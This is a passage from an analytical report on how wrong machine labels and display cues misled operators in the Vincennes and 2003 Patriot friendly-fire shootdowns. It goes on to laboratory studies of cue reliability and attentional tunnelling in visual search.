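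| Distance from ship | Altitude recorded by Aegis | Altitudes crew members recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 miles | 8,400 ft | 12,000 ft |
| 22 miles | 9,200 ft | 10,300 ft |
| 15 miles | 11,000 ft | 11,000 ft; 7,700 ft |
| 10 miles | 12,950 ft | 10,000 ft and falling; 7,800 ft |
| 8 miles (impact) | 13,500 ft | 7,000 ft |

A man who was tracking air contacts remembered the aircraft at 12,000 feet when it was 25 miles away and at 7,800 feet when it was ten miles away, a descent of 4,200 feet. Aegis recorded a climb of 4,550 feet over the same stretch. He said of the 7,800-foot figure, "That, I haven't been able to get out of my mind."

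The airliner passed through 7,800 feet again as it fell to the sea, 33 seconds after the first missile hit it. Fogarty's team traced another sailor's memory of 7,800 feet to that moment, so some of the testimony about the approach probably describes the crash. Not all of it can, because the investigators concluded that reports of falling altitude began 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire.

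For a time, the crew's version was also the official one. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first said that the plane was diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet and was outside its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Fogarty found that the plane was climbing inside the corridor.

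### What the screens left out

Rogers and his senior advisers worked mainly from four large screens, each 42 inches square. These could show an aircraft's position, course, speed and identity, but not its altitude in real time. Altitude appeared as a number in a list on the smaller readout at each console. To find out whether the aircraft was climbing, an officer had to read the number, remember it, look again and subtract.

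At the recorded speed and rate of climb, two altitude readings ten seconds apart would have differed by about 300 feet, which is easy to overlook in a gun battle. But the crew was reporting a descent of 1,000 feet per mile, which would have lowered the reading by about 1,000 feet in the same ten seconds, so even a rough comparison would have exposed the mistake.

The trend mattered because height alone was weak evidence of whether the aircraft was a threat. According to *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996), crews generally don't regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as a threat and are more wary of one below 10,000 feet, but find aircraft in between hard to classify. Flight 655 was between those heights for its last two minutes.

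The "F-14" tag was based on weaker evidence than anyone could tell from the large screen. The identification device received replies from one area at a time, and the operator had to move that area by hand. Fogarty's team concluded that he had left it over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. A military aircraft on the ground there could have answered, since atmospheric conditions that day were carrying signals unusually far. Aegis's main computer never linked the military code to the airliner. It recorded one code throughout, in the mode that civilian aircraft use, although military aircraft can use it too. The tag remained after the momentary reply, and nothing beside it showed how old or weak the evidence was.

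The display may have misled the officers in a similar way. The airliner's corridor was 20 miles wide, but the screen in front of Rogers's air-warfare adviser showed it as a single line. Flight 655 was 3.4 miles from the centre, well inside the corridor. Rogers took that distance as evidence that it was not an airliner, because the airliners he had seen before kept to the centre line.

### Was the descending aircraft a different one?

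Aegis gives each contact a track number, and the airliner's number changed from 4474 to 4131 during its approach. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, Rogers asked for an update on 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots. The answer was correct for 4474, but the computer had by then reassigned that number to a US Navy jet elsewhere over the Gulf.

The U.S. Department of Defense timeline partly supports this account. At 10:22 an operator on Vincennes briefly selected a contact numbered 4474, which was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. Two crew members remembered the airliner's speed as 445 and 450 knots, while Aegis recorded about 380. The match in speed is suggestive, but the entry gives only one altitude for the distant aircraft, 11,900 feet, so it can't show whether that aircraft was descending. Fogarty's team ruled out a related fault,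 in which two aircraft carry the same number at once. The question remained open, and a Naval Postgraduate School study, *The Vicennes incident*, re-examined the investigation's data to explore how far swapped numbers could have contributed. *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* uses the conflicting accounts of the shootdown to argue that the military should change how it reconstructs such events.

Swapped numbers could explain one false report to Rogers, but they are a weaker explanation for most of the reports, because the man who made those had the airliner itself selected on his console.

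### Expectation, and a simpler mistake

That man was the tactical information coordinator, who kept the officers informed over a crowded voice circuit. He was convinced the aircraft was an F-14. He used every gap on the circuit to report it, in case the officers forgot about the aircraft during the surface fight, and towards the end he was reportedly yelling. His readout would have shown the aircraft climbing.

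Fogarty asked a navy psychiatrist and a physiologist for help, and they suggested "scenario fulfilment", which means unconsciously reading data to fit an expected story. The crew had several reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence reports had warned of one around the 4 July holiday, Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and in 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS Stark. American crews in the Gulf were also used to challenging military aircraft. In the month before the shootdown, their ships issued 150 challenges to aircraft, of which 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners, although more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the area every week.

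Scenario fulfilment explains why a mistake would fit the expected story, but it explains this particular mistake less well. The two specialists arrived after the hearings had closed, so they were interpreting an event whose outcome they knew. Fogarty's team also raised the more mundane possibility that the coordinator had called out distances that listeners took for altitudes, or had confused the two on his readout.

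The remembered figures fit a mix-up between distance and altitude well. The coordinator recalled 11,000 feet at 11 miles and 10,000 feet at ten miles, and General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, described the reported descent as 1,000 feet per mile. In each case the altitude in thousands of feet equals the distance in miles. A few recollections can't prove a mix-up, but reading distance as altitude would have made an approaching aircraft appear to be in a steady dive. The crew's expectations would then explain why nobody questioned it.

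### Who should have checked

Crist, who reviewed the investigation, put more weight on how Rogers had organised his team. Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer into the seat beside him. An inexperienced officer who had not finished qualifying took over the post that would normally have double-checked reports from the consoles. The air-defence officer beside Rogers also had to radio headquarters about both fights. He passed on the reports of a dive without looking at the readout in front of him, and later said he had "no reason to doubt them". Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats, which he considered the greater danger.

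Crist thought that the last report of a dive "may have been pivotal". Crowe disagreed, arguing that without the F-14 label the aircraft would still have been unidentified, silent and closing, and Rogers would have had to treat it as hostile. Time summed up the leaked findings in the title *Blaming Men Not Machines*, but the men weren't punished. Crowe recommended against the one letter of censure that Crist had issued, and the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, had it withdrawn.

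Crowe's argument is hard to reconcile with two of Fogarty's opinions. Fogarty thought that altitude is among the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone. The aircraft's silence was also weak evidence of hostile intent. Fogarty's team thought the pilot was probably too busy to be listening to the distress frequency, and found that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for. On the military frequency, Vincennes addressed its warnings to an "Iranian F-14".

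David Carlson, captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides, saw an aircraft climbing steadily with no fighter radar and judged that it was no threat. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study* reports that, to him, track 4131 had not behaved like a combat aircraft. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he kept this to himself because he assumed that Aegis gave Vincennes a better picture. So the data were good enough for a correct reading, at least on a ship that was 18 miles from the gun battle and not in the aircraft's path.

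The display and the crew's expectations probably reinforced each other. The crew had to look away from the main screen to check the altitude, and men who were already sure what the aircraft was had little reason to do so. Crowe seems to have accepted part of this. He insisted that Aegis had worked as designed, but recommended that the large screens show whether a contact was ascending or descending, and that the captain have a way to separate crucial information from the rest. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Carlucci promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators.

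### Ten teams in a laboratory

The navy also started a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. Hutchins and colleagues trace it to the incidents involving both Vincennes and Stark, whose captain had not fired on the aircraft that attacked his ship. A display that merely made captains slower to fire would have helped with the false alarm on Vincennes but not with the miss on Stark.

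Hutchins and Kowalski (1993), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, first ran pilot sessions to find out what mistakes crews make with ordinary displays. Ten teams worked in a mock-up of an Aegis command centre built from six personal computers. After about an hour of training on the equipment and a practice run, each team worked through three scenarios set in the Persian Gulf, in which aircraft or boats of uncertain origin approached, ignored warnings and eventually left. The researchers varied the workload and the ambiguity.

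No scenario had a correct ending, so the researchers studied how the teams reached their decisions rather than counting hits. An expert observer noted each team's errors, the two senior officers rated their own workload, and the researchers analysed transcripts of the teams' speech. The observers recorded 148 errors, or about five per run. The most common was losing the tactical picture (33 cases, 18 of them in a single scenario), followed by failing to act on communications (21) and being slow to detect or respond to an important contact (15).

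In one scenario, team members repeatedly gave a neutral aircraft's track number in place of a hostile one's, both in reports and in orders. That the same kind of confusion occurred without anyone shooting makes the track-number account of Vincennes more believable. The teams also did little to test an approaching aircraft's intentions. Only one team changed its ship's course to see whether the aircraft would follow.

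These pilot sessions had limits. Teams improved with practice on the equipment, and the four support staff on each team varied enough to affect the senior officers' performance. Hutchins and Kowalski planned to fill those posts with trained assistants in later experiments. The error counts are a reasonable guide to what a new display should help with, but they don't show how often such errors happen at sea.

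### A ranked list with its reasons attached

*Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, by Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, describes the prototype that followed. It had six modules and was meant for a ship's captain and the tactical action officer, who helps the captain direct combat.

The track summary showed the current data for one contact and the system's assessment of whether it was a threat. The track history plotted the contact's speed, altitude, course and range over time, along with the reach of its weapons and the ship's. It would have shown Flight 655's climb as a rising line, so operators would not have had to remember earlier altitudes and subtract them. The response manager showed each planned action, such as a warning or jamming, as a bar on a distance scale, running from the earliest to the latest point at which the action would work. A pointer moved along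 the scale with the contact. Another module compared the contact's features with those typical of threats and non-threats, and marked whether each one fit, did not fit or was unknown.

The fifth module, called the basis for assessment, bears most directly on the Vincennes case. For each reading of a contact, hostile or not, it listed the evidence for, the evidence against, and the assumptions an officer would have to make to accept it. Hutchins and colleagues based this on research into how people handle contradictory evidence, which found that people tend to build a story early, consider few alternatives and find it hard to add more, even when new data don't fit the story.

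For Flight 655, the evidence for a hostile reading might have included the military airfield, the closing course and the unanswered warnings. The evidence against it would have included the steady climb and the absence of fighter radar. To accept the hostile reading, Rogers would have had to assume that an attacker was climbing as it approached and keeping its radar off. He might have accepted that, since he knew F-14s could fly with their radars off, but he would have known he was making the assumption. The panel would have been less useful if the software had treated the "F-14" tag as correct and listed it as evidence.

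The last module was a priority list of every contact that needed attention. Each row gave the next action, how soon it was due and the latest alert, and clicking the alert opened a history of earlier ones. The designers added the list because teams in the early experiments had overlooked important contacts. An officer who doubted a contact's place on the list could open the basis for assessment to see why the system ranked it so high.

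Showing the reasons for a ranking is clearly better than showing only the order, although Hutchins and colleagues don't explain how the system assigned priorities. Officers are also more likely to ask why a contact is at the top than why another is near the bottom, so the reasons would probably help them catch more false alarms than misses.

The designers seem to have changed their minds about filtering information. In 1993 Hutchins and Kowalski expected the new display to filter out everything but potential contacts of interest. The later description emphasises that the system did not filter information, and that officers could call up the raw data on any contact. People who tried earlier versions had said they wanted to see the data before deciding to fire. For the same reason, the designers preferred "status" displays, which show what is happening, to "command" displays, which give the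 user instructions without reasons. The response manager combined both kinds of display.

### Did it work?

Hutchins and colleagues write that the prototype significantly improved the decisions of experienced officers in tests, and that the officers liked it. Their description gives no figures, so readers can't judge how large the improvement was or which of the six modules produced it. If most of the benefit came from the altitude graph, a designer who copied the priority list would gain little.

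*A Benchmark Usability Study of the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Schmorrow, 1998) tested a second version, which was spread over two monitors. The goals were for participants to complete 90% of the tasks, rate the system at least "somewhat easy" to use and report being at least "somewhat satisfied". The system missed the first two goals and met the third. All the participants enjoyed using it and expected it to be a significant step forward.

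Schmorrow tested the interface and deliberately did not study decision-making, so these results don't contradict the earlier claim of better decisions. They do show that users' enthusiasm is weak evidence that a system works. People who couldn't reliably complete the tasks still thought the system would be a major advance, and a navy that relied on their opinions would have had no reason to fix it.

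TADMUS still influences new designs. *Design Considerations for Augmented Reality Supported Tactical Decision Making Systems*, a 2026 symposium paper by Smarr, Davis and colleagues, credits the original display with improving officers' awareness and reducing their mental workload. The paper proposes an alert system for augmented reality, which overlays digital information on the user's view of the real world. The system sorts alerts into five tiers. The most urgent appear in red at the bottom centre of the view, with a sound, and stay until the user acknowledges them. The least urgent appear in grey, without a sound, in a panel on the right that the user can resize or collapse.

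The proposal follows the TADMUS principle that software should support a decision without making it, and it keeps less urgent information available without letting it compete for attention. Smarr and colleagues have not yet evaluated it with users. They specify how each tier looks and sounds, but not the criteria for assigning an alert to a tier. The newest alert always goes on top, so a second-tier alert could appear above a first-tier one that arrived a few seconds earlier.

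The paper focuses on alerts and describes nothing like the panel that listed evidence against identifying a contact as hostile. On the Vincennes, a red alert about an approaching F-14 would have drawn even more attention to an incorrect label.

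## Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The wrong labels came from the software, whereas on the Vincennes a sailor had typed the wrong label beside the aircraft. The Patriot software first classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. Ten days later it reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, and the interceptors hit a US Navy F/A-18. The two shootdowns killed three airmen.

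A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van where two operators run engagements. A battalion headquarters directs a group of batteries. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes a semi-automatic mode, in which the system fires only if an operator authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it.

John Hawley is an army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. An engineer told him that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among airliners and friendly jets. When it entered service in 1984, the guidance to units was not to use the automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for operators to handle each step themselves. Hawley thinks the war led the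 army to trust the automatic mode more than it should have.

### The Tornado

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003, and its pilot had just begun his descent when a Patriot crew fired on it. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry, reports that the crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent an "identify friend or foe" challenge and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

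The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Its account implies that the launch needed a decision by the crew, so doing nothing would probably have saved the Tornado. But the ministry doesn't say which mode the battery was in, and in automatic mode it would have shot the Tornado down if the crew had done nothing.

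The sources also disagree about the decision time. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts it at less than ten seconds, compared with the British board's one minute. The two figures may cover different parts of the engagement, but neither source explains how it arrived at its figure. The board's figure looks better founded because the board had witness statements from both countries and the aircraft's data recorder. The difference matters because a crew might be able to radio a neighbouring battery in a minute but not in ten seconds.

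### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Batteries put their launchers on standby but left the engagement software in automatic mode, so missiles would no longer launch if the crew did nothing.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to his aircraft carrier. He had written home that Patriot missiles were among his main worries, according to UPI (2003). The Patriot system reported an incoming ballistic missile, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare the launchers, but he either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries under him were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired. Keeping launchers on standby had meant that a person had to act before the system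 could fire at a target it had labeled a threat, and readying them removed that protection. Hawley doesn't say how long the director had to decide.

Accounts differ on what the software had mislabelled. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported US Central Command's finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. Hawley attributes the track to radar interference and doubts that the crew ever knew they had engaged an aircraft. The interceptor's own seeker was searching for a ballistic missile and found White's jet instead. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that when Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile tracks, or "ghost tracks". If that happened here, the agreement of the three stations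 was much weaker evidence than it seemed, because the radars were causing the error together.

Central Command found that soldiers had violated launch procedures, but its public summary didn't explain the misidentification, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. An army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, and that the crews had done what the army trained them to do.

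### How the label set the deadline

According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in this war, only against ballistic missiles and, in self-defence, anti-radiation missiles. If the symbol for the Tornado had meant "unidentified aircraft", the crew would have had little reason to fire and no reason to hurry. The missile label brought the same radar track under the self-defence rule and created a deadline, because a crew that spends too long identifying a real anti-radiation missile may be killed by it. Watching the aircraft descend or asking another unit about it could have corrected the label, but both took time that the label made seem scarce.

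The crew's only check was an identification challenge, which the Tornado didn't answer. A reply could have exposed the mistake, but the silence added almost no evidence that the track was a missile. Missiles don't answer challenges, so a crew would expect silence from one, and the Patriot software had already used the lack of a reply as one of its criteria for classifying the track as a missile.

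According to the Ministry of Defence, the software's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. Even so, the system would not have labelled the Tornado a missile if the aircraft had replied in Mode 4, the encrypted form of identification. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, and the cockpit might not have shown it. The battery could send Mode 4 challenges but had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, though the codes would have helped only if the Tornado could still answer in Mode 1.

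The battery's isolation made both problems worse. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it contacted headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought this might explain the missing codes, and that with a wider view of the airspace the crew would probably have recognised a friendly aircraft with broken identification equipment. The Defense Science Board found that even well-equipped batteries could be "very much alone", because there were no links for comparing tracks from different radars.

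Training then discouraged the crew from using what time they had. The army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and this crew had practised recognising generic threats more than spotting false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command found no negligence and said the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement. That is consistent with the British findings, and it reflects badly on the procedures, because following them led a crew with formal control over the launch to kill two allies.

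In a third incident, on 25 March, a US Air Force F-16 fired on a Patriot battery. The battery's radar had locked on to the aircraft, and the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one. Nobody was hurt. Like the Patriot crews in the other two incidents, the pilot had a wrong identification and a reason to act on it immediately.

### Watching a machine that is usually right

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who ran the army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concluded that this was too much to expect of crews. Patriot had turned its operators into supervisors who watch a machine and step in when it fails, which people do badly. Their attention fades when nothing happens. When something does, they must first work out what is going on, using skills they have had little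 chance to practise.

*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level 6, it gives the operator a limited time to veto the suggestion and then carries it out. Patriot's two modes correspond roughly to these levels. If a distracted or confused operator does nothing, the system holds fire at level 5 but launches at level 6. Hawley later judged that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, whatever the rules on human control.

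Hawley reports that Patriot had misclassified tracks in operational tests before the war, but developers did not fully fix the problem and crews' training did not warn them about it. The army's board criticised "rote drills" and said that the system was too lethal for crews trained to such a low standard. Hawley had drafted a paper on these dangers in 1992, so he had some stake in being proved right, but the army board and the Defense Science Board reached much the same conclusions about training and trust.

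*Machine Failing* doubts that more experienced crews would have made much difference, since they would still have had little time or information with which to overrule the software. It puts more blame on the development process, which didn't test whether operators could cope until it was too late to redesign the system. The paper is persuasive about where the faults came from, but it probably understates what a better crew could have done. According to the British board, waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. The order that killed White was dangerous only because the director didn't have in mind what "ready" would do, and training can teach that.

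### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

There is a serious case for letting such a system fire quickly. Hawley and colleagues argued that missiles now approach too fast for crews to manage without automation. In 2017 Hawley still thought near-autonomous operation was necessary against a mass attack, when operators who distrust the machine could do as much harm as those who trust it too much. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the missiles caused any damage or deaths. In 1991, by contrast, a Scud that Patriot failed to intercept killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran.

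Those deaths show how lopsided the stakes can be. Let p be the chance that a missile label is right, and suppose that a missile kills 28 people if nobody fires, while firing on a mislabelled jet kills its crew of two. If interceptors always work, firing costs fewer lives on average when

28p > 2(1 − p)

which holds for any p above about 7%. On these assumptions a crew should fire on a label that is wrong nine times out of ten. Dhahran was an unusually deadly strike, so the real threshold would normally be higher, but the defenders of fast defaults are right that a missile label needn't be certain to justify a launch.

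Almost everything in the sky over Iraq was friendly. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in 30 days, or more than 4,000 for each ballistic missile. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is an error rate of about one in 20,000, which a test of a few hundred flights would be very unlikely to reveal. Yet those two shootdowns made up 18% of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units. (*Machine Failing* gives three out of 12, but its third incident is the F-16 firing on a battery.) The count leaves out false labels that never led to a launch. The Register (2004) carried one account of a representative of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, bursting in to tell a crew not to shoot.

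Nine of the ten targets engaged as ballistic missiles really were ballistic missiles, a share far above the 7% threshold. The Tornado was the only target engaged as an anti-radiation missile. One case is too few to estimate an error rate, but it fits the British board's complaint that the criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile were too broad for Iraq.

The calculation also compares firing with never firing, but the crew facing the Tornado could have fired later. Waiting is much riskier against a ballistic missile, where a few seconds may use up the last chance to intercept. It was more useful against a track whose next turn might have shown what it was, and using one fast default for both lost that benefit. The Defense Science Board thought the largely automatic design suited heavy missile attacks. Nine missiles in a month was not a heavy attack, although crews could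 not have known beforehand that so few would come.

### What changed afterwards

After White's death, the air force, which controlled Patriot operations, overcorrected at first by withdrawing the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence. They now needed specific permission, but ballistic missiles often arrive before anyone can obtain it. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, and that luckily no more missiles came. The air force still held the authority to fire in 2017.

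The British recommendations concentrated on identification. They included checking every aircraft's equipment after take-off and adding a cockpit warning for every kind of failure. The Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that work on them was under way. The Defense Science Board asked for safe return corridors, better links between radars and more operator control. It also wanted Mode 4 repaired. Mode 4 had performed poorly in exercises, and the board was puzzled that this had never led to a robust fix.

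Engineers changed the default with a control called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). It requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. It replaced the practice of leaving launchers on standby, so a crew could have its launchers ready without giving the software permission to fire.

The army also tested a larger command post at battalion level, similar in concept to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser, to give the people making firing decisions more complete information. Hawley reports that friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent" in the 2006 test of the new software and command arrangements.

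Training changed less than the equipment. Crews now practise incidents like those of 2003 and learn to question the system's labels. But by 2017 the army had not substantially lengthened the courses, and it still moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient. Hawley wrote that similar errors still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events did not follow the script.

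## Experiments on cues and recommendations

The crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries acted on wrong labels, but each shootdown happened once and had several causes, so it is hard to tell how much the display contributed. In a laboratory, researchers can show the same scene with and without a cue, or make the cue wrong on purpose, and count what people find. Some experiments measure attention, meaning what people look at and overlook. Others measure judgment, by recording whether people change their minds when a machine disagrees with them.

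Cues exist because searching is slow. Warden, Wickens and colleagues, in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, a paper from 2023, estimate the average time it takes to find a target among similar objects as

search time = a + nT/2

Here n is the number of other objects, T is the time needed to look at one and reject it, and a is the time needed to confirm the target and respond. The formula halves nT because a searcher finds the target, on average, after rejecting half of the other objects. A perfect cue leaves one object to inspect, so the time falls to a + T. Warden and colleagues estimated a at 4.6 seconds and T at 0.33 seconds from an earlier experiment. With these values, a search with a perfect cue takes about 5 seconds however many objects there are. Without a cue, it takes about 10 seconds with 32 other objects and nearly three minutes with 1,000.

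The formula is rough, since bright or oddly shaped objects attract the eye without a cue, but it explains why cues become more valuable as a scene gets more crowded. It covers only the target that the cue marks and assumes that the cue is right.

### The target without an arrow

In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) studied what happens to unmarked targets. They seated 16 people in a room whose walls showed hilly terrain and asked them to act as army scouts. Eight were civilians at the University of Illinois and eight were army personnel, six of whom worked with the university's officer training programme.

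The scouts searched for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines while doing a second task on a simulated helmet display. An arrow on the display pointed to every tank and half of the mines, but never to a soldier. On one trial in ten, a nuclear device also appeared close to a tank or a soldier, with no arrow pointing to it. The device stood out more from the background than the other targets, and the researchers told participants that reporting it took priority.

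Participants found mines much faster with the arrows, although they found more than 90% of them either way. But they reported the nuclear device only 53% of the time when it was near a marked tank, compared with 72% when it was near an unmarked soldier. The published test statistic implies that this 19-point gap was about as large as its standard deviation across participants, which is a big effect for such a small study.

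Part of the gap may come from how the trials worked. Each trial ended when the participant reported one object, so "missing" the device meant reporting the tank or soldier first. An arrow led people to a tank quickly, but a soldier took longer to find, which gave them more chance to come across the device. The detection times fit this explanation, because when people did find a device near a marked tank, they found it quickly. The difference in appearance between tanks and soldiers could also have contributed.

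This doesn't make the result an artefact, since an analyst who closes a task after confirming one target would miss things for the same reason. But if people miss the device because they stop searching, requiring them to keep looking after the first find might help more than making the arrow fainter.

Yeh and Wickens (2001), in *Display signaling in augmented reality*, tested the same idea with 16 military personnel, who piloted a simulated drone and searched for targets camouflaged in the terrain. The cues were right either every time or 75% of the time. According to a later summary by Amelia Warden, the psychologist who led the 2023 study, cues again helped people find the targets they expected. Unreliable cues helped less, but people who used them were less likely to overlook important unmarked targets. Yeh's (2000) dissertation, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality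 Displays*, describes the same pattern, but it came from the same laboratory a year earlier and may not be independent evidence.

If the pattern holds, designers face a trade-off. A unit that improves its detector from 75% to nearly 100% will follow good cues more often, but its operators will have less reason to look anywhere else. The improvement would do the most harm with kinds of target the detector was never trained to mark.

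### The blindness doesn't always appear

Later experiments have found this drawback less consistently. *Enhancing Visual Search Performance* (Warden, 2024) reports three experiments in which people looked for a routine target, which a cue sometimes marked, and a rarer, more important target that no cue marked. The first used a wide desktop screen, the second an augmented-reality headset and the third a virtual landscape that participants moved through.

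Warden then pooled the data from 119 people. They missed the important target about 4 or 5 percentage points more often when a cue marked the routine one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 point fewer errors to 10 points more. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in seven if cueing had no effect. The effect size, d, which measures the difference in standard deviations, was 0.12. A d of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

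This is weak evidence both for and against tunnelling. The important target appeared on few trials, so Warden could easily have missed a small tunnelling effect, and the trend was in the same direction in all three experiments. But the interval makes an effect as large as Yeh's 19 points very unlikely for this task.

Work at Flinders University in Australia offers one explanation for the mixed results. Nicoll (2024), in *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness*, built a video game in which players acted as military lookouts and clicked on any threats they saw. Cues marked some of the common threats but never the rare one. In the first experiment, the rare threat appeared repeatedly, and cueing other threats had no reliable effect on how often players missed it. In the second, it appeared only once for each player, and players with cues missed it more often than players without them, even when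 the cues carried no useful information. In the third, which used virtual reality, informative cues again led to more misses, but uninformative ones made little difference.

The number of appearances probably matters because a target that keeps turning up is no longer a surprise. Surprise made a similar difference to the pilots in the simulator studies. An experiment that shows people the same "unexpected" target many times will therefore tend to understate the danger from a truly unexpected one. Expectation can't be the whole explanation, though, since Yeh's scouts knew about the nuclear device and still reported it less often near a marked tank.

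### When the cue is wrong

In the experiments on tunnelling, the cue marks a real target, and the problem is what it leaves unmarked. In 2023, Warden and colleagues studied cues that were themselves wrong. They asked 56 psychology students to find one of 48 objects built from coloured toy blocks and arranged around a room. Each student studied a picture of the target for five seconds, then searched while wearing a headset that projected images onto the real scene. Students could also answer that the target wasn't there.

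The students searched without help and with three kinds of cue: an arrow that pointed at an object in the room, a small map with the object marked, and an icon that kept the picture of the target on view. The cues were always right for half of the students and wrong on two trials out of 12 for the other half. On those two trials, a look-alike that differed in two features, such as colour and shape, replaced the real target. The researchers warned the second group, in capital letters, that the cues might not be perfectly reliable.

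The arrow was the best cue when it was right and among the worst when it was wrong:

| | Cue right | Cue wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89% correct | 13% correct |
| Icon | 80% correct | 43% correct |
| No cue (all trials) | 65% correct | |

When the cue was wrong, students did about as badly with the small map as with the arrow. They took longer to answer on wrong trials with all three cues, so some of them apparently sensed a problem, but with the arrow they usually chose the look-alike anyway. The gap between the arrow and the icon on wrong trials was very large (d = 2.59), although it came from only 28 students, each of whom had two wrong trials per cue.

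The comparison slightly favors the icon. On wrong trials the arrow pointed at the look-alike, while the icon still showed the true target without marking a location. Students with the icon could check what they saw against it, but those with the arrow had to rely on memory. An operator who has only a box around a truck is in a similar position to the students with the arrow, and one who can also see a reference picture of the launcher is better off. Using the picture takes time, though, and students were slower with the icon than with no cue.

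The figures can be used to work out how reliable a cue has to be before it is worth having. If r is the share of cues that are right, overall accuracy is 0.89r + 0.13(1 − r) with the arrow and 0.80r + 0.43(1 − r) with the icon:

| Cue reliability | Arrow | Icon | No cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89% | 80% | 65% |
| 90% | 81% | 76% | 65% |
| 80% | 74% | 73% | 65% |
| 70% | 66% | 69% | 65% |
| 60% | 59% | 65% | 65% |

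The arrow beats the icon when more than about 77% of cues are right, and is worse than no cue below about 68%. These figures assume that people would treat a 60% cue as they treated an 83% one. They would probably learn to trust it less, so their accuracy with the arrow would fall more slowly. Even so, the 68% figure is close to a rule of thumb that Warden takes from earlier research, that a person does better alone when reliability is below 70%.

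*The Effects of Highlighting, Validity, and Feature Type on Air-to-Ground Target Acquisition* (Conejo, 1998) tested how well people could match a target on a map to the view ahead of an aircraft. The map highlighted the correct target 60% of the time. Correct highlighting did not significantly improve performance compared with no highlighting, and wrong highlighting made it worse. Conejo, an air force officer, advised against highlighting targets unless the highlighting was guaranteed to be accurate. That seems too strict, because no detector could meet the standard and the students with an arrow that was 83% accurate did better than those without one.

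### Rejecting the right cues

The students would have done better by following the arrow every time, which would have given them a score of 83% instead of about 76%. Compared with always following it, they lost 9 percentage points by failing on 11% of the trials where the arrow was right, and gained 2 by catching the error on 13% of the trials where it was wrong.

Some of the failures with a correct arrow may have been slips rather than deliberate refusals. If they were refusals, the students rejected correct arrows almost as often as wrong ones, and checking barely helped them judge whether the arrow was right. This is a clear laboratory example of formal control without effective control. The students had the authority to reject the cue, a button for doing so and a warning that they might need it, but they did not remember the target clearly enough to know when to press the button.

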